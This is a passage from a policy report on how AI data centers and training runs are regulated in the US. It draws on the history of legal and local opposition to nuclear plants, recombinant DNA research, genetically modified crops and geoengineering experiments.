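The bill gives developers a year to hire their first federal auditor, but Section 9 has no delayed start. Illinois might therefore be unable to require an audit for up to a year after the bill became law, before the federal duty began.

Trahan's November version, of which only a summary is public, would turn the clause into floor preemption, which lets states keep stronger rules. It is unclear whether Illinois's audit requirement would count as stronger, because both laws would require an outside check on whether a company follows its own plan. A court might have to compare which companies each law covers, how often it requires an audit, and what the auditor may see. It would also have to decide whether to compare only the audit requirements or the laws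 as a whole. Illinois would have a much stronger case if it amended its law to require two audits a year.

At the panel, Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let the ordinary rules on conflicting laws settle direct contradictions. Schruers wants a consistent national standard, which a federal minimum wouldn't provide because any state could set stricter rules. The burden on developers would depend on the subject of the laws. A company that passes the strictest state's audit has probably satisfied the others, but no company can comply with two laws that require opposite things.

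### The White House accord

The administration's alternative to a binding law is a set of promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

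The accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and it covers several of the largest developers. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. By contrast, California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets the state take disputes to a San Francisco court.

The promises could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor may be deceiving its customers. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue under the consumer protection laws that California is already using against OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would leave those general laws in place. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as broad as "internal controls".

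### Faster federal permits

The administration has gone further on permits, where agencies can change some procedures without Congress. A developer that wants to fill a wetland or stream generally needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Neighbors normally see a public notice and have time to comment. Hoplamazian reports that early in 2026 the Corps allowed data center developers to skip the notice period. A resident can still complain to the Corps or sue, but may not learn about the permit until construction starts.

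The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed letting developers start building a data center before it has an air permit, and ending the public participation requirements for another environmental permit. Neither proposal was final as of August 2026. Developers would still need air permits under the first proposal, but it could weaken those permits considerably, because a regulator will find it harder to refuse the turbines meant to power a building once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

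On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, had introduced with others in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would change federal permitting and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect ratepayers from data center costs. The law Trump signed on December 3 has the same main elements, so it appears to be this bill. It gives developers faster federal decisions and households some protection from higher bills.

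These changes may not speed up construction much. Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Hoplamazian that zoning, state and city permits, grid connections and supply chains tend to hold up data centers more than federal permits do. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group, said the record for data center computing capacity had doubled about every seven months since late 2024, with no clear acceleration after Trump's orders. He added that growth might have slowed without the orders.

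The federal government can avoid a town's zoning on land it owns. In the summer of 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on public land inside Boulder City, Nevada. Residents had no say, and the bureau did no environmental assessment specific to the project. The city, which was still working out its own policy on data centers, will have to provide emergency services and some utilities to the site.

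The city council voted unanimously to appeal the approval, and Representative Dina Titus asked Nevada's governor to halt state tax breaks for data centers on federal land. The city's communications manager, Lisa LaPlante, said people had become more outspoken against data centers since federal officials stepped in. Officials are now writing rules for future projects in Boulder City, but they can't use those rules to refuse a project on federal land.

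## What opponents of nuclear power won through licensing and state law

Boulder City has no power to refuse a data center on land that a federal bureau controls. Counties near planned nuclear plants had a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, because only a federal agency could decide whether a reactor was safe enough to build. Yet American utilities went from ordering about 40 reactors in 1973 to ordering 13 in total from 1975 to 1978, and none for the next three decades. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. If permit disputes caused this decline, they can restrain a whole technology. Opponents certainly delayed plants and helped close one that was already finished, but utilities also had financial reasons to stop ordering reactors.

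### Two licenses and two hearings

A company needed a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and later an operating license to run it. Until 1975 it applied for both to the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over licensing. Each application could lead to a hearing, where intervenors questioned the company's witnesses before a licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts.

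Companies liked this arrangement because they could start building before finishing the design. The Supreme Court approved the practice in 1961, when labor unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit. The arrangement gave opponents a second chance to object with better evidence, though the company had spent most of its money by then. Boards almost never refused an operating license. One refused in January 1984 because it doubted the quality of contractors' work at the Byron plant in Illinois, then approved the plant later that year after hearing more evidence.

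In 1989 the NRC began to offer a combined license to build and operate a plant, and Congress confirmed the change in 1992. The main hearing now comes before construction. When the plant is nearly finished, opponents can get another hearing only by showing that the company has failed, or will fail, one of the tests listed in its license. They can't reopen the question of whether the design was safe enough.

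Opponents can still win the first hearing. In March 2013 the NRC upheld the denial of a combined license for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, because the applicant belonged to the French company EDF and the law forbids foreign control of a US reactor. That summer EDF announced it was leaving the American nuclear market, according to Common Dreams (2013).

### What the courts gave and took away

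Opponents of nuclear power won their most important court victory in a case about the original Calvert Cliffs plant, which Baltimore Gas and Electric was building on Chesapeake Bay. Until the National Environmental Policy Act took effect on January 1, 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission had maintained that it had no authority to consider any environmental harm except radiation. The commission then took eleven months to write full rules for applying the act, and opponents of the plant challenged those rules.

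In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found four faults in the commission's licensing rules. Licensing boards could ignore environmental damage unless somebody raised it at the hearing. They couldn't consider it at all in hearings announced before March 4, 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met its water standards, the commission treated the matter as settled. And if a plant already had a construction permit, the commission wouldn't consider changing the design until the company applied for an operating license. By then, the court wrote, changes might cost so much that the operating-license hearing would become "a hollow exercise".

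The court told the commission to weigh environmental costs against benefits at every important stage, and to consider halting construction while it did so. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a comment in Environmental Law Reporter, noted that the ruling implicitly applied to every other federal agency. According to Wikipedia's article on the case, the commission stopped licensing reactors for 18 months while it rewrote its rules.

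But the judges also said they probably couldn't overturn a license just because they would have weighed the costs differently. In April 1972 the same court refused to stop construction of another plant during its environmental review, calling the request premature, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972). Opponents had won a better study and a delay, but the Calvert Cliffs plant still got its first operating license in 1974.

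Opponents then tried to get courts to improve the hearings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted the commission to consider nuclear waste when it licensed the Vermont Yankee plant. AASHTO's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* recounts that the commission licensed the plant, studied the effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, and wrote a rule for all later cases. It held a hearing on the rule but didn't let opponents cross-examine witnesses, and the D.C. Circuit found this procedure inadequate.

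In April 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that courts generally can't make an agency add procedures beyond those the statutes require. The justices complained of "judicial intervention run riot" (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee*, 1978). Opponents could still argue that the commission had skipped a required step or ignored the evidence, but they couldn't ask a judge to order a fairer kind of hearing than the statutes required.

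The same judgment reversed a ruling against the Midland plant in Michigan, whose opponents wanted the commission to consider energy conservation as an alternative. The Court said the opponents should have given the commission specific evidence instead of just raising the subject. Midland's owner spent about $4 billion on the plant but abandoned it in 1984, before the reactors ever ran, partly because some of its buildings were sinking into badly packed soil.

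### California's argument about money

Some opponents had already turned to the states. In California, campaigners collected enough signatures to put Proposition 15 on the June 1976 ballot. It would have barred new reactors unless the legislature found, by a two-thirds vote, that their safety systems and waste disposal worked, and it could have forced existing reactors to cut their output. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed a milder set of laws, which would take effect only if Proposition 15 failed. One barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, so California got a moratorium on new plants through the legislature's laws instead.

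The state's moratorium stopped companies from planning reactors, even though the state had not inspected any. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators declined to exempt it. That year Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison sued the state, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium. The trial judge agreed. He also found that further investment in reactors had become "an unreasonable risk" because of the moratorium and the Energy Commission's failure to make the findings the law required.

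In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium, but the majority did so on narrow grounds. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it, where the plant may be built and what customers pay. A state may not ban reactors on safety grounds, even temporarily, and it may not regulate how a company builds or runs a reactor for any reason. But it may refuse a new plant because the plant would be a bad investment.

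California had to show that its law was about investment. A legislative committee had explained that reactors were running out of room to store used fuel. Without a permanent place to put it, utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. The law depended only on whether the federal government had approved a disposal method, and left federal officials to judge whether the method was safe.

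The utilities called this a pretext and pointed to Proposition 15, which had openly cited harm to people and land. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive. It said that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could in any case have refused each plant separately on economic grounds. Two justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, would have let states ban new reactors for safety reasons too.

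The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* reported that seven other states had also effectively barred new reactors. The decision gave opponents a reason to argue about cost, even if they mainly feared accidents. Voters had already been more receptive to arguments about cost than about safety. In November 1976 they defeated nuclear safety initiatives in six more states, but Missouri's voters forbade utilities to charge customers for a plant that wasn't yet producing electricity, so a utility there had to finance construction itself.

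*California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) criticized the Court for giving little guidance on preemption, and Vermont later had trouble applying the decision. In 2010 its state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the Vermont Yankee plant run past 2012. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued. In August 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the state laws behind that vote because legislators had repeatedly talked about safety while passing them, and one had suggested finding another word for it. Two weeks later Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable.

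This case may matter to opponents of data centers. If Congress reserved catastrophic AI risk for the federal government, a council that refused a data center while its members talked mainly about dangerous models would give the developer similar evidence. The council would be in a stronger position if it had a real concern about water or noise and had documented it.

### Shoreham

In the mid-1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced plans for a reactor at Shoreham, New York, which it expected to cost about $75 million. A local group contested the construction permit in hearings that began in 1970, and LILCO got it in 1973. By the late 1980s, the company had spent about $5.5 billion on the reactor. General inflation would have raised the first estimate only to about $275 million. The reactor had grown since that estimate, and LILCO had labor problems, changed the design repeatedly,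 and had to replace faulty backup generators.

Suffolk County's leverage came from a federal rule adopted after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 and officials were badly prepared to evacuate people. The NRC required every plant to have an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles before it could operate at full power. Shoreham is on a long, narrow island, so many residents would have had to drive toward the plant to leave. In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in planning one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

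LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. In 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do police work. Federal courts let the county stay out of the planning, but a federal judge blocked a county law that made it a crime to take part in a drill without the county's permission.

The refusal delayed the plant for years while LILCO paid interest on its debt. In 1985 the state's utility commission ruled that the company had spent nearly $1.4 billion imprudently and could not charge customers for it. The following year the legislature created a public authority with the power to take over LILCO.

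In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's emergency plan without the county's cooperation, on the assumption that local officials would help in a real emergency. But by then LILCO was negotiating with the state. In February 1989 it agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for $1 and close it, in return for rate increases that would keep the company solvent. The NRC granted a full-power license that April, but LILCO never used it, and the reactor only ever ran in low-power tests. The closure was expensive for the people the plant's opponents represented, because Long Island's customers paid for most of the plant through their bills.

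The same tactic failed at Seabrook in New Hampshire. Part of its emergency zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit evacuation plans in 1986. The NRC used its new rule to license the plant in 1990, and Seabrook is still operating. Massachusetts had less control over the owner's finances than New York had over LILCO's. But New Hampshire had a law like Missouri's that kept the plant's main owner from charging customers for the plant while it was being built, and the company went bankrupt in 1988. Opponents of both plants depended on the operating license, because without that requirement LILCO would have had no reason to wait for the county. AI models don't need a similar license.

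### How the issue moved, and what happened abroad

According to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, the Atomic Energy Commission, a few members of Congress and the industry dominated nuclear policy from 1947 to 1974. To find out how they lost control, Baumgartner and Jones examined decades of press coverage, congressional hearings, regulation and stock prices.

They found that magazine articles about nuclear power were mostly favorable through the 1950s and became mostly critical by the late 1960s. Regulators tightened their rules as scientists and local intervenors raised doubts. More congressional committees then began to hold hearings, and more of those hearings were critical. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and soon took away the powers of the joint committee that had overseen it. Courts and state utility commissions became more involved,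 and investors lost confidence. Much of this happened before Three Mile Island, which suggests that a campaign against AI development need not wait for a disaster.

Their data show when the dispute moved more clearly than what effect the moves had. Construction costs were rising in the same years, and higher costs alone could have worried legislators and investors. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applied the theory to Britain, found some support for it but also weaknesses.

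Comparing countries can help separate the effects of politics from those of economics, because the oil shocks affected all of them. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in four democracies. He asked how easily critics could get a hearing from the government and how well the government could carry out its own policy.

| Country | Access for critics | Government's ability to carry out policy | What opponents mostly did | Result by the mid-1980s |
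|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Worked through parties and a referendum | A promise to close all reactors by 2010, after finishing 12 |
| United States | Open | Weak | Joined licensing cases, sued and used ballot initiatives | Long delays and many cancellations, without a national decision |
| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrated | Most of the program went ahead |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Demonstrated, occupied sites and sued | Long delays and a stalemate |

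According to Kitschelt, opponents' access to government affected how they protested, and the government's strength affected what they achieved. American opponents could take part in many proceedings and make nuclear policy harder to carry out, but no single victory could change it for the whole country. Swedish opponents had a better chance of winning a national decision, though Sweden later abandoned its deadline for closing its reactors.

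Four countries are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways. France's state-owned utility could borrow with government backing and build similar reactors one after another, while LILCO was a private company building its first. French opponents also won sometimes, as when President François Mitterrand canceled a plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, after his election in 1981. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* found that dependence on imported energy mattered but could not explain why the debate took such different forms in France, which imported 75 percent of its energy, and Germany, which imported 58 percent. It also emphasized the ties between governments and their nuclear industries.

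Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examines what opponents of nuclear power achieved in 18 countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Public opinion, disagreement among political leaders and the design of institutions all affected the results, but how much each mattered depended on what the opponents wanted. A good venue for stopping one plant may therefore be a poor one for ending a nuclear program.

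### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Slower growth in demand probably explains more of the fall in orders than anything else. Until 1973 Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years. Afterward it grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year, which doubles it in 28. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that never came, and they canceled coal plants in the same period. If this explanation is right, opponents played a small part, by persuading commissions in some states that the utilities' forecasts were too high, which made it harder to justify a plant.

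High interest rates made any delay more expensive. If a utility had spent $1 billion on a plant that couldn't yet sell electricity, a two-year delay would add about $145 million in interest at 7 percent, and about $320 million at the 15 percent or so that many utilities faced in the early 1980s. The same hearing or lawsuit could therefore do more than twice as much financial damage when rates were high, though opponents had no influence over rates. A technology company that pays for data centers out of its profits would be less vulnerable to the interest costs of delay.

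It is harder to say how much opponents contributed to cost overruns. In 1986 the federal Energy Information Administration found that 75 reactors had cost about three times their original estimates, even without interest. Much of the increase came from inexperienced builders, poor management and designs that changed during construction. Some came from new safety rules, which opponents had demanded and sometimes helped to write. Opponents can fairly claim part of that increase, although regulators would have tightened many rules anyway as they learned how large reactors behaved. Opponents also made overruns more damaging to utilities by persuading state commissions not to pass the full cost on to customers.

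Most of the fall in reactor orders had happened by 1975, before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't explain it. The accident did contribute to the cancellation of plants already under construction, because it led to new safety requirements and frightened investors and people living nearby. It also helped opponents who were ready to use it, such as Suffolk County.

The combined license does not seem to have made new nuclear plants much easier to build, which suggests that licensing was not the main obstacle. Georgia Power's two new reactors at Vogtle received combined licenses in 2012 and did not have to go through the old second hearing, but they started about seven years late and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Two similar reactors in South Carolina did not have to go through the second hearing either, and their owners abandoned them in 2017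 after spending about $9 billion. Supporters of nuclear power often blame the regulator for much of the industry's slow growth. At a recent U.S. House hearing, Representative Eric Burlison said the NRC had delayed the industry's expansion for decades, and President Trump has ordered the agency to decide on license applications within 18 months.

In the 2010s, cheap gas also discouraged new orders. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, said in 2013 that no utility executive who cared about customers' bills would think it was the right time to build a reactor (Common Dreams, 2013).

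Together, these explanations suggest that opponents sped up a decline they could not have caused alone. They did best against plants that were already over budget and whose owners needed state permission to recover the money. They did not eliminate nuclear power, which still supplies nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

Electricity demand is now growing again. *Just Nuclear* (Righetti, Lewis et al., 2026) describes a planned expansion of nuclear power for users that include AI data centers. One of the first new projects is TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower chose the older licensing route, so opponents there can ask for a hearing on the operating license. They would have to make their case while utilities are short of electricity, a problem opponents seldom faced in the late 1970s.

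## What opponents of genetic engineering won by contesting experiments

Regulators can study the design of a reactor like TerraPower's before anyone builds it. An AI training run is closer to an experiment, because the developer doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The public has contested experiments before. In the 1970s and 1980s, councils, county supervisors and judges held up recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join pieces of genetic material and put the result into a living cell, usually a bacterium. Critics feared that an altered organism would escape and multiply, and that nobody could recall it. They won delays and some lasting rules, but most of the research went ahead.

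### Cambridge's citizen jury

In 1974 some biologists themselves called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the hazards. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, released safety guidelines. These set the level of laboratory each type of experiment needed, from P1, which was fairly ordinary, to P4, the kind used for the deadliest germs. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

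Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a Boston newspaper put the plan on its cover, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing, which took place on the day NIH released its guidelines. Professors and deans testified, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less hazardous experiments could continue. The term "good faith" suggests that the council was relying on Harvard and MIT to cooperate.

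The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people wanted him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral members, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan rejected that idea in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find an expert who hadn't taken a side. He chose nine residents who did no biological research, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, a doctor and a nun.

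The board could hire consultants, ask the universities for their laboratory plans, and take questions from the public. It met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides, according to Cambridge Day. At least 35 people gave 75 hours of testimony, and the members deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, scientists set up stalls in the street and showed council representatives around their laboratories. The council extended the moratorium for three months so that the board could finish.

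In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. On February 7 the council, including Vellucci, passed an ordinance 9 to 0. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, but NIH could impose them only on research it supported. It banned experiments more hazardous than those NIH allowed in a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria. Laboratories had to check whether altered bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include an outsider approved by the city's health board,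 and a new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. If NIH later decided that an experiment needed fewer precautions, the change applied in Cambridge only if the city committee agreed. The health commissioner could close a laboratory for a violation, which probably worried Harvard more than the fine of $200 a day.

Vellucci failed to get the research banned, but the city gained a permanent role in overseeing it. When companies became interested in manufacturing with recombinant DNA, the council brought back the review board to study the question (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge still requires permits for this kind of work and has become one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. The moratorium did temporarily displace some research. Lydia Villa-Komaroff,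 a molecular biologist at Harvard, moved her experiments to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island and returned after the moratorium ended.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The residents on the board showed that laypeople can work through a technical dispute, but they depended on witnesses to identify the dangers.

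### The Berkeley potatoes

Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some common bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice form. Lindow and Panopoulos had removed the gene for that protein and planned to put the altered bacteria on potatoes and other crops, where they might crowd out the unaltered bacteria. NIH's 1976 guidelines had banned all outdoor releases of modified organisms, but since 1978 the agency's director had been able to make exceptions.

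NIH announced the proposal and invited comments, but received none. Its advisory committee backed the proposal only 7 to 5, with two abstentions, in October 1982, so the NIH director delayed approval. The scientists then cut the number of test sites from six to one. The committee backed the smaller proposal 19 to 0, and the director approved it in June 1983.

That September, Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, sued with his Foundation on Economic Trends and others. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, as opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor had. The act applies to federal agencies, and the university wasn't one. But the university took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and in return it needed NIH's approval for any outdoor release, even one NIH wasn't paying for. Approving the potato test was therefore a federal action, and NIH had to consider the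 test's environmental effects first. If it hadn't done so properly, the approval was invalid and a court could stop the university from proceeding.

A trial judge blocked the test in May 1984, about a week before the planned date, and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release. On appeal, in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the first order and lifted the second. In 1976 NIH had warned that altered organisms might spread from a laboratory and multiply. Yet the minutes of the committee that approved the potato test contained only one sentence on this danger, which a reviewer had copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. The court told NIH to study the danger seriously before the test could go ahead.

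The Foundation on Economic Trends held up one experiment, but NIH did not have to find that the test was safe, and it could go on approving other releases if it studied each one properly. The court declined to require a single study of all outdoor releases, though it told NIH to consider doing one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summaries of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987) and *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), the foundation later asked for broader studies of animal research and of NIH's revised guidelines and lost both times.

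The foundation was also lucky. It had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and could have lost the right to object in court as a result. The majority excused this because the case was new and important. Judge George MacKinnon, who reluctantly agreed with the result, complained that the foundation had delayed a "vital experiment" and left the court with a thin record. A similar case would be harder to win today, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on most questions about the content of an environmental review.

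### Why a private company still needed permission

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, wanted to spray similar bacteria on strawberries. NIH's guidelines were mandatory only for institutions that took its money for this research, so they were voluntary for private companies. Rifkin's foundation asked the trial court to stop NIH from approving companies' tests as well. In June 1985 a judge refused, finding "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms", as the Pink Sheet reported. Even if he had agreed, a company that didn't need NIH's approval could have run its test without it.

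The company needed a permit anyway, under pesticide law. The altered bacteria were supposed to displace other bacteria, and the Environmental Protection Agency decided that this made them a pesticide. The agency took public comments, including the foundation's, and in November approved a test on 2,400 strawberry plants (EPA, 1985).

The company had not consulted local officials in Monterey County, where it planned to do the test. In early 1986 the county supervisors unanimously banned the test for 45 days and later extended the ban. State officials threatened to sue, since California generally doesn't let counties regulate pesticides. The county's lawyer replied that the bacteria were living things and that a county may decide where people keep animals. He said a duck that eats snails is "still a duck", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*.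 Monterey County later adopted a permit rule that normally keeps such experiments at least a mile from occupied homes. Meanwhile, the company admitted that it had already tried the bacteria outdoors, on trees on its roof. The EPA fined it $13,000 and suspended its permit.

The company looked for another county. San Benito's supervisors approved the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacteria Field Test OKd*, but the company eventually used a field near Brentwood, in Contra Costa County. On April 23, 1987, a state judge refused to stop the test, saying there was "no credible evidence" that it could do harm. Vandals pulled up most of the strawberries that night. According to Baskin's *Testing The Future* (1987), a scientist in a protective suit sprayed the plants the next morning in front of dozens of reporters and one protester, and finished within half an hour.

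Lindow planted his potatoes five days later near Tulelake, close to the Oregon border. EPA had approved his test too, but in August 1986 residents had persuaded a state judge to halt it for less than three weeks under California's environmental review law. The short halt made the university miss a whole growing season. Since it had to wait until spring anyway, it agreed to reconsider the environmental effects with the residents, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC Agrees to Delay Landmark Trial of Engineered Bacteria* (1986) reported, and it later prepared a full report on them.

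Neither test caused any known harm, and later ones attracted little protest. But the years of delay had changed what companies were willing to develop. Baskin found that the company Mycogen killed its modified bacteria before spraying them because dead bacteria were easier to get approved. Other companies altered bacteria with chemicals or radiation, which was less precise than genetic engineering but largely unregulated. Opponents who worried about unpredictable organisms are unlikely to have wanted this. An executive at the biotechnology company Agracetus said that more than a handful of companies had given up on modified microbes, though a trade association's survey got too few answers to confirm it.

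Companies also changed how they dealt with the public. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, Crop Genetics International held town meetings near its proposed test sites and met federal officials before it applied for permits. Its chief scientist called this "just a cost of doing business".

### Modified crops, in Europe and the United States

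Once companies had modified plants to sell, opponents began contesting product approvals. In the European Union, a company needed approval before it could sell a modified crop, and national governments took part in the decision. Approvals stopped after October 1998, although no law required this. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new crops until the EU had rules for labeling modified ingredients and tracing them through the food supply.

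The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay", but it did not decide whether the crops were safe or order the EU to approve any. European opponents kept most of what the halt had won them. By the time of the ruling, the EU had adopted the labeling and tracing rules, though it had also started approving crops again. In 2015 it let national governments ban growing an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and 17 countries did so across their whole territory.

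American opponents had no comparable approval to withhold, so they tried local bans. In March 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed the country's first county ban on growing modified crops and animals, by 56 to 44 percent, although the industry spent more than $600,000 opposing it. The county is known for wine grapes, and no company sold a modified grape, so the ban cost most farmers very little. Marin County's voters passed a similar ban that November. Lake County's supervisors rejected one the next year by 3 to 2, and Kings County's supervisors passed a resolution supporting modified crops. Since 2015 a California county has needed the consent of the state's agriculture secretary to adopt new rules on crops or seeds.

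Seed companies test new varieties on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, where the climate allows several crops a year. In 2013 the county council required large growers to disclose which pesticides they used and which modified crops they grew, and to leave unsprayed strips around places like schools. Four companies sued, and a federal judge struck the ordinance down in 2014 because the state already regulated these matters. An appeals court agreed in November 2016. On the same day it ruled against a ban on modified crops that Maui County's voters had passed. It found that federal law overrode the ban for plants still in regulated field trials and that state law overrode it for crops already on the market.

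After the counties lost, the state legislature was the obvious place to go next. In 2018 it required users of the most tightly restricted pesticides to report what they sprayed, and barred them from spraying near schools during school hours. The legislature had enacted statewide part of the ordinance Kauai passed five years earlier.

Opponents of genetic engineering in Vermont sought labels rather than a ban, and the state began requiring them on food made from modified crops on July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Obama signed a federal labeling law that overrode Vermont's. The federal law applied nationwide, but it let companies use a code that shoppers had to scan instead of a written label. People who want states to keep their own AI laws fear that a national law with weaker requirements will replace those too.

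### Two climate experiments that stopped

Opponents have had more success against small experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the earth. Harvard researchers planned to launch a balloon from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test equipment. That flight would have released nothing, but on a later one they hoped to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust into the stratosphere and measure what it did. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the research could lead to a dangerous technology. In March the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon pulled out, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked with the Swedish public. The flight never took place,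 and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

In April 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to learn whether such particles could make clouds brighter. The ship is a museum at a pier leased from the city, and in May officials ordered a halt, saying the experiment violated the lease. The city's consultants then found no measurable risk to health, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the spraying resume. Several members were unhappy that the researchers hadn't properly told the city about it beforehand.

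In both places, the researchers needed somebody else's property, and the owner's refusal was enough to end the test there. No regulator had to find the experiment unsafe. The refusals did not prevent tests elsewhere if someone was willing to host them.

### What a training run has in common with these experiments

Opponents of each experiment knew where it would happen, or found out while it was still going on. They could also ask someone to intervene, because the researchers depended on public money, an approval or a public landlord.

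| Experiment | Where it was | Who could say no | When opponents could respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | University laboratories | The city council, with the universities' cooperation | Before Harvard finished its P3 laboratory | A seven-month pause, then permanent rules |
| Berkeley's potatoes | A university field near Tulelake | NIH, EPA and the courts | Before planting | Nearly three years' delay after the first court order |
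| The company's strawberries | A field in a known county | EPA, the state and, arguably, the county | Before spraying | The company moved to another county |
| Harvard's balloon | A launch site in Sweden | The launch company | Months before the flight | Canceled |
| Sea-salt spray in Alameda | A ship at a city pier | The city, as landlord | After spraying began | Stopped |
| A frontier training run in the US | One or more data centers, usually undisclosed | Nobody outside the company and its suppliers, without a new law or a court order | Often only after the model is finished | |

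The Berkeley scientists had to name their field in advance and get new approval to change it. A training run also happens in a physical place, but neighbors usually can't tell when a data center is being used for one.

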